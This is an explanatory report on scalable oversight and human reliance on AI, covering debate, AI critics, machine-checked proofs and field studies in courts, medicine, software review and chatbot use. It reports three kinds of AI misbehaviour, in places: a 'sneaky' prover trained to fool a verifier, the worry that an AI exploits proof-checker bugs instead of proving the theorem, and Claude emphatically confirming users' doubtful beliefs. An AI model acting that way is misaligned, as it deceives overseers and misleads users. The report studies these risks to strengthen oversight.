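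The proof requires honest arguments that remain convincing when their probabilities are slightly off, which excludes some true conclusions. For instance, if a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% certain, the chance that they all hold is about 37%. The proof also assumes idealised debaters and does not show whether people would judge the final, smallest claims correctly.

### AI-written criticism

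In a simpler method, the judge receives an answer and an AI-written list of its possible flaws. To reach a correct verdict, the judge must be able to confirm a flaw the AI has pointed out, which is often easier than finding it. Nobody has to argue for the opposite answer, and the judge can ignore any criticism that seems wrong.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders and colleagues, found that AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, in about the same time. People also gave the answers lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used. The number of flaws people reported doesn't show that their overall verdicts became more accurate. Someone who sees a long list of minor flaws might reject a good answer.

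*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. An AI critic then commented on particular lines, and contractors rated its comments on how many serious problems they covered and how many nonexistent bugs they described.

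McAleese's team found that AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that did not exist. Counting these false reports matters because a critic can find more real bugs simply by reporting more problems. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A reviewer can often settle a disputed comment about a program by running the code. Someone reviewing a legal argument or a medical plan has no such test, and might be unable to tell an invented flaw from a real one.

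### Training an AI to be easier to check

Developers could also train the AI to write answers that a weaker judge can follow. In Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, three kinds of model learn from each other over several rounds:

1. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
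3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. Each person saw one solution and no opposing argument, so they had to follow its steps to judge it correctly. As training progressed, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. Training against a weak AI judge had therefore made correct solutions easier for people to recognise, even though no people took part in the training.

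The decline on the sneaky prover's solutions could matter even though the developer would release only the helpful prover. Someone reading a solution can't tell which kind of prover wrote it. If a model resembled the sneaky prover on some questions, people would be worse at catching its errors there than before the training. The verifier also has to learn from solutions known to be right or wrong, which are easy to get for the experiment's grade-school mathematics problems but not for questions that people can't answer.

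### When no expert has the answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. For an answer that no expert can check, people would have to trust a method because it had worked on easier questions. Computer-checkable proofs are an exception, because checking them correctly does not depend on a person's judgement.

Breaking a hard question into easier ones might extend what people can check, but some of the pieces may still be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a future AI is secretly working against its developers. People would have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that question, and experts might well disagree. Misjudging its relevance could make any conclusion that relied on the experiment wrong. The method still helps if people find each piece easier to judge than the whole, but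 it isn't yet known how often they do.

Specialists can sometimes rule out wrong answers even when none of them knows the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist excludes one of the wrong ones, with each equally likely to be the one excluded. If the AI chooses the excluded answer in a share *s* of cases, its accuracy is

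1 − (*K* − 1)*s*

With five possible answers, an AI that picks the excluded one on 5% of questions is right on about 80%. The specialists identify only a quarter of its mistakes, but that is enough to estimate the total. The estimate would be too low if the specialists tended to exclude obviously wrong answers that the AI would never choose. The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, which many new scientific questions don't have.

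Christiano and colleagues saw a limit to debate and similar methods, even if they worked perfectly. AI assistants might teach people a great deal of new science, and people could then label harder cases in the vault. But training an AI to have some knowledge might take much less work than explaining that knowledge in a way people understand. For example, predicting how a protein folds may take far less work than explaining why it folds that way. A human simulator could then report what the best-informed person would believe and still be wrong about tampering that relied on the unexplained knowledge.

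Researchers can measure whether an oversight method weakens as the difference in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research by Engels and colleagues on four games in which a weaker AI oversaw a stronger one. For a given difference in skill, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger AI improved. A judge's accuracy in any of these experiments therefore applies to the difference in ability tested, and would probably be lower with a more capable AI.

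## Machine-checked proofs and the limits of human understanding

In mathematics, people no longer need to understand a proof to find out whether it is correct. If an AI writes a proof in a suitable formal language, an ordinary computer program can check every step, and the check is equally strict however capable the AI is. In November 2026, mathematicians used such a program to confirm within about a day that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with AI was correct, although nobody understood all of it.

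### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Someone first writes a formal statement of the claim. A person or an AI then writes a proof in which every step applies a permitted rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how small the steps can be. Suppose we define the whole numbers by starting with 0 and giving each number a next one, and define addition by two rules: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* + next(*b*) = next(*a* + *b*). The proof is then

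2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4

A program can check each equals sign by comparing the symbols with the rules and definitions, without any information about what numbers are for. It can check proofs of deep theorems in the same way, though they have far more steps.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing machine-checked proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce. A convincing style helped wrong answers get past human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it has no effect on whether the checker accepts a proof.

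Proof assistants became attractive partly because some proofs had grown too long for people to check. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of it as the first proof of a major theorem to rely on computer calculation. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of about 60,000 lines in 2005. The Kepler conjecture, which Thomas Hales proved, states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

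AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, using Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

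### A correct proof of the wrong claim

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement means what people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Someone might formalise it as follows:

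For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0. An AI asked to prove or disprove the statement could disprove it in a line or two, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof. Anyone who heard only that a computer had checked the disproof might think the AI had overturned one of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

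Suppose the author means to exclude zero by adding the condition *a* > 0 but types *a* < 0. No natural number is below 0, so the statement covers no numbers and is true for that reason alone. It has a very short, valid proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's equation.

A finished proof is good evidence that nobody accidentally made the statement false, as in the version that allowed zero. It gives no evidence about whether someone made the statement too easy, as in the version with the mistyped sign, so people have to read the statement to find that mistake.

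An expert can easily read a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Xena reports that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and that nobody was known to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, but that would not rule out a definition that made the theorem too easy. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned that a poorly executed rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

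Readers can also assume that a check covered more than it did. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. That proof is correct, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more, but a reader who took the code as a check of the whole paper would have been wrong.

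The easiest way to cheat in a machine-checked proof is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which reduces the proof to one line. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a registry for Lean proofs, lists added axioms among the things that readers must rule out. Software can list every axiom a proof uses, but people have to decide which ones to allow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which it equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17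 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but people did have to read the statement. In words, it is:

For every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s* and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The statement would be false without the exception for negative even integers, because the function is zero at −2. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone worded it to make the proof easier.

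The remaining checks were mechanical. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools then confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The communities announced on November 21 that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

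A bug in the kernel could still have let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, although Breitner had never seen one do so unprompted. Running several checkers makes such an exploit much harder, because a false proof would have to pass all of them. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are closer to Goldman's independent witnesses than three chatbots are.

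Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. It checked the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge wrote that it builds on Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a related result about curves, but admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument. A version in ordinary prose, drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge decided not to publish it.

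Maier concluded that nobody could explain the proof from end to end. On November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still described it as lacking a complete human explanation. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly and plans to write it up properly. In contrast, mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before a computer checked it. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, experts spent months verifying it, and mathematicians had studied it for three decades before Claude produced a version that a computer could check in full.

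### Certified but not understood

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold whether or not the people who proved them follow Alpöge's argument. The AI's output therefore has a very large influence, which doesn't depend on anyone trusting the AI. Mathematicians accepted the proof because of the checks, so most of them are deferring to the people who read the statement and ran the checkers, much as Hardwig's physicists deferred to each other.

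Building on the proof requires more. The proof covers the zeta function and a family of similar functions named after Dirichlet, but not the broader families to which mathematicians would like to extend the result. Anyone trying to extend it would want to know which steps depend on special features of the functions already covered. They could ask an AI to explain, but the kernel checked only the code. A wrong explanation could therefore accompany a correct proof, just as some of OpenAI's papers claimed more than their code proved.

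Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but described solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify over many years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warned that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster could damage this process. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 statement of the same ideal, that mathematicians produce "human understanding".

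In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He agreed that mathematics gets its value from understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. But mathematicians wrote those pages, so somebody had worked through each part. That may not be true of the Riemann proof. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret such proofs together. They may well succeed, though without the prospect of being first to solve the problem.

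### Software that cannot crash

Engineers can use the same methods to prove facts about programs. They usually look for crashes by fuzz testing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs. This finds many bugs but cannot show that none remain. There are more than 10^240 possible inputs of 100 bytes, which is too many for any computer to try, but a proof can cover them all.

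Machine-checked software proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They show that each program will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, making a memory error or failing a check written into its code. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a type of chip called RISC-V.

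This leaves out larger inputs and any part of a library that the test programs don't use. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't automatically apply to the same library compiled for a different kind of chip, such as the one in most laptops. A real chip could also behave differently from the model of it used in the proofs.

A program can avoid crashing and still do the wrong thing. A login program that accepted every password would satisfy a no-crash guarantee. To rule that out, somebody would have to write another formal statement about who should be able to log in. A manager who read that an AI had "proved security properties" of a library could easily conclude that the library was secure, which is a much broader claim than the proofs support.

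### Physics answers that corrected the answer key

Physicists usually have to check a calculation against someone else's work, because few calculations come with a formal proof. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished problems they had already solved. Each problem would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of less than $3.

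Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors, which showed that Astra had been right in every case.

In an experiment on over-reliance, a physicist who followed Astra on the disputed problems would have been scored as over-relying until the experts corrected the answer key. This kind of scoring error becomes more likely as AI improves. If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and an AI on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right about 72% of the time when the two disagree.

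Rechecking disagreements between the answer key and the AI does not catch mistakes they share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number could be correct, and the researchers had to decide which to accept.

A correct number does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems in theoretical physics, includes problems that change the conditions of published results. On these problems, giving AI systems tools substantially reduced their calculation errors but left the number of conceptual errors about the same. Chandra and colleagues write that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after physicists have chosen a theory and worked out what to ask of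 it. In their experience, AI agents are not yet good at judging which questions are interesting.

### Questions without a checker

A kernel can settle a question only if the answer follows logically from assumptions that people have stated exactly. Most medical questions don't meet this condition. Whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, depends on the state of their lungs, which nobody can deduce from axioms. A proof might establish that the software in a drug pump never requests more than 5 milligrams an hour, but doctors would need trials and observation to know whether 5 milligrams an hour is safe for someone with failing kidneys.

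Policy questions also depend on facts about the world, and they are often imprecise. The farming cooperative's board in Anthropic's experiment, for example, had not defined productivity. Anyone who formalised the board's question would have to choose a definition. If an AI made that choice, the choice could determine the recommendation even if a computer checked every later step. The check might make the choice harder to notice, because readers would see a certified result.

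In ethics, people can sometimes state their assumptions exactly and still disagree about them. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a rule for allocating donated kidneys, and the AI proves that its rule would save the most years of life, given the hospital's survival estimates. Such a rule would tend to favour younger patients. Even if the proof were flawless, a doctor who believes that every patient has an equal claim to a kidney would reject the rule's aim. Formalising the argument would help the doctor and the hospital see exactly where they disagree, but they would still have to decide whose aim to adopt.

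## Field studies and usage records of deployed systems

Judges, doctors and software engineers seldom have a proof checker to tell them whether an AI's output is correct, but they can usually override it. Records of their decisions show how people treat AI advice at work, where the errors are real and the results matter. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many go unnoticed, but researchers who use these records often don't know which outputs were wrong, because an error that everybody in an office misses may leave no trace.

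### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of a new arrest before trial, and recommended either release or detention. The judges overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. Overall, they released 83% of defendants, close to the 84% the algorithm recommended releasing, but not always the same people.

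To find out whether these overrides made decisions more accurate, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. The share must be the same because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk.

This comparison lacks outcomes for jailed defendants, who can't miss a hearing, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly. The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges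 saw similar defendants. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%, the trend suggests that releasing all of them would raise the rate to 12%.

By this method, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, their overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic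 factors such as race.

Most of these judges would have done better to defer more often, which is the opposite problem to automation bias. The same was true of the doctors who could have matched a language model by copying its diagnoses. The judges had little chance to learn this, because a judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. The result applies to decisions with a single measurable aim. Bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge passing sentence can have several aims and might have a good reason to override an accurate forecast.

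*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding an algorithm's recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when its risk predictions stayed the same. At the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly after the vote, and misconduct changed little. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. When a judge agrees with an algorithm, researchers therefore can't tell from the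 court's records whether the judge deferred to it, found it convincing or used it to justify a decision already made.

### Hotline workers and a faulty score

The best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 and flagged the most serious ones for "mandatory" investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault then made some of the tool's inputs appear as zero, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later worked out what the scores should have been.

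Workers investigated 66% of all the cases the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, because when social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

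By the rejection ratio, though, the workers did only modestly well on flagged cases. They rejected 43% of mistaken flags and 34% of flags overall. If between a tenth and a third of the flags were mistaken, the workers were about 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to reject a mistaken flag as a sound one. The people who judged used-car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment did about as well. But this comparison is unfair to the hotline workers, who could have good reasons to reject a sound flag. The score measured only one of the things they had to consider, and the county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it lacked the capacity for more.

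De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to the original records, which still contained the correct information. The workers had also learned the job without the tool. Both conditions help when the system has the facts wrong but the correct ones are available elsewhere. The bail judges had a harder task because they were disputing a forecast, which they could not check against any file.

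The tool changed the workers' decisions. Among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. But they may not have been checking the score for errors. Someone who ignored the score and read only the file would also have investigated more of the underrated families. The workers probably combined the score with their own reading of the case, which would catch some errors without anybody noticing that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But workers might instead have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the files.

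### Mammograms read with AI

A randomised trial avoids some of the problems of court and hotline records, because it has a comparison group and can follow everyone afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

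The researchers then counted the cancers that screening had missed, using "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers aimed to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%. The estimate was a 12% reduction (95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase), so the result met that goal, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented interval cancers. Both kinds of screening cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

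Screening with AI also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This measure counts a cancer as missed only if it appears before the next screening (an interval cancer). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within about two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any harm. A real benefit is more likely, according to the position paper, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

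These results are much more encouraging than those of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Both results can be true, because MASAI compared two complete procedures and did not measure how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes. The radiologists may have followed many of those mistakes and still found more cancers overall, because the AI was usually right and drew their attention to things they would have missed.

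The AI also affected the screening before any radiologist could accept or reject its advice. Mammograms it scored low went to one radiologist instead of two, so no second reader could disagree with the first. A hospital that checked only whether its radiologists were reading critically would miss this effect.

### Does AI wear away the skills needed to check it?

The most direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

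*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies performed with the AI switched off, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

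The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group of similar doctors who had no access to AI in the same months, so a seasonal change or a general trend could explain some of the fall. Selection could also explain some of it, because the patients examined without AI may have differed from earlier patients once AI was available. An association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The Polish researchers had thought there might be a small effect, but The Hospitalist quotes them as saying that a fall of this size, in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, indicates a real change in behaviour.

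In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They found no lasting decline in how often the doctors detected a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
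|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, although the two studies counted different growths.

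Pedersen and colleagues point out that the studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unassisted colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results would make sense if doctors search less actively while they regularly use AI, and this effect fades after they stop. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI was marking polyps. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

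A temporary lapse would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would still harm patients if the AI failed during a working day. Neither study covers doctors who use AI for many years, or those who never learned to work without it. In a study of six endoscopists (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*), training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. AI's effect on skill may therefore depend on whether people use it while they are still learning what to look for or only after they have learned.

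### Twice as much code, with less review

Software companies keep unusually complete records of who wrote each change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later reversed it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

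The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. To reduce the resulting selection bias, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They attribute an increase of about 50% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase was shared by all developers, and the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

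The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing code grew by half. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
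| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The AI's code may have been as good as the developers' own, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. More defects may also have gone unnoticed, because developers reverse a change only after somebody finds a problem with it.

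Suppose that 2% of changes contain a serious defect, and developers discover and reverse half of these, or 1% of all changes. If the defect rate doubled to 4% but developers discovered only a quarter of the defects, they would still reverse 1% of changes. The company's records would look the same, even though the share of changes with an undiscovered defect would have risen from 1% to 3%.

Other signs are mixed. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a large increase in obvious defects. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop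 suddenly, but that slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, could have gone undetected.

The reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's code more than they trusted their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged into the shared code. People probably reviewed less because they had too much to review. They relied on AI's code without trusting it much, and teaching them to be more sceptical would do little to fix this.

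*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were commenting less on code changes at 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, the same share as before. The share for changes made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Counting approvals would therefore miss most of the decline. Some of the fall in comments might be harmless, if newer code needs fewer corrections or takes more lines to do the same thing.

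In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could tell that participants followed about 80% of the wrong answers they received. A software company that looked only at its own records might conclude that its reviewers catch a much larger share of errors. To find out whether they do, it would have to plant defects or pay for a thorough inspection of a random sample of approved changes.

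### When people ask a chatbot what to believe or do

Most people who consult a chatbot have no reviewer, and any record of what happened next is in the conversation itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone astray: the AI could encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements on the person's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the person's own values.

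The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to less than 1% in those about software.

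The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who never realise they were misled won't mention it, and those who do realise may not come back to tell the chatbot.

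Classification errors could instead inflate the rates. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. If the procedure wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one in a year. But severe cases probably recur among a smaller number of vulnerable users.

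These figures don't measure the rate of over-reliance, because the researchers did not know the right answer to most of the questions, and many, such as whether to leave a partner, don't have one. The records do give some idea of how the influence works. When Claude encouraged a doubtful belief, it usually agreed emphatically with something the user already thought, and seldom invented facts. Users often asked for this confirmation and built on it. In conversations about decisions, they commonly asked for complete scripts and accepted them with a word such as "perfect". This looks much more like uncritical acceptance than anything in the court or hotline records.

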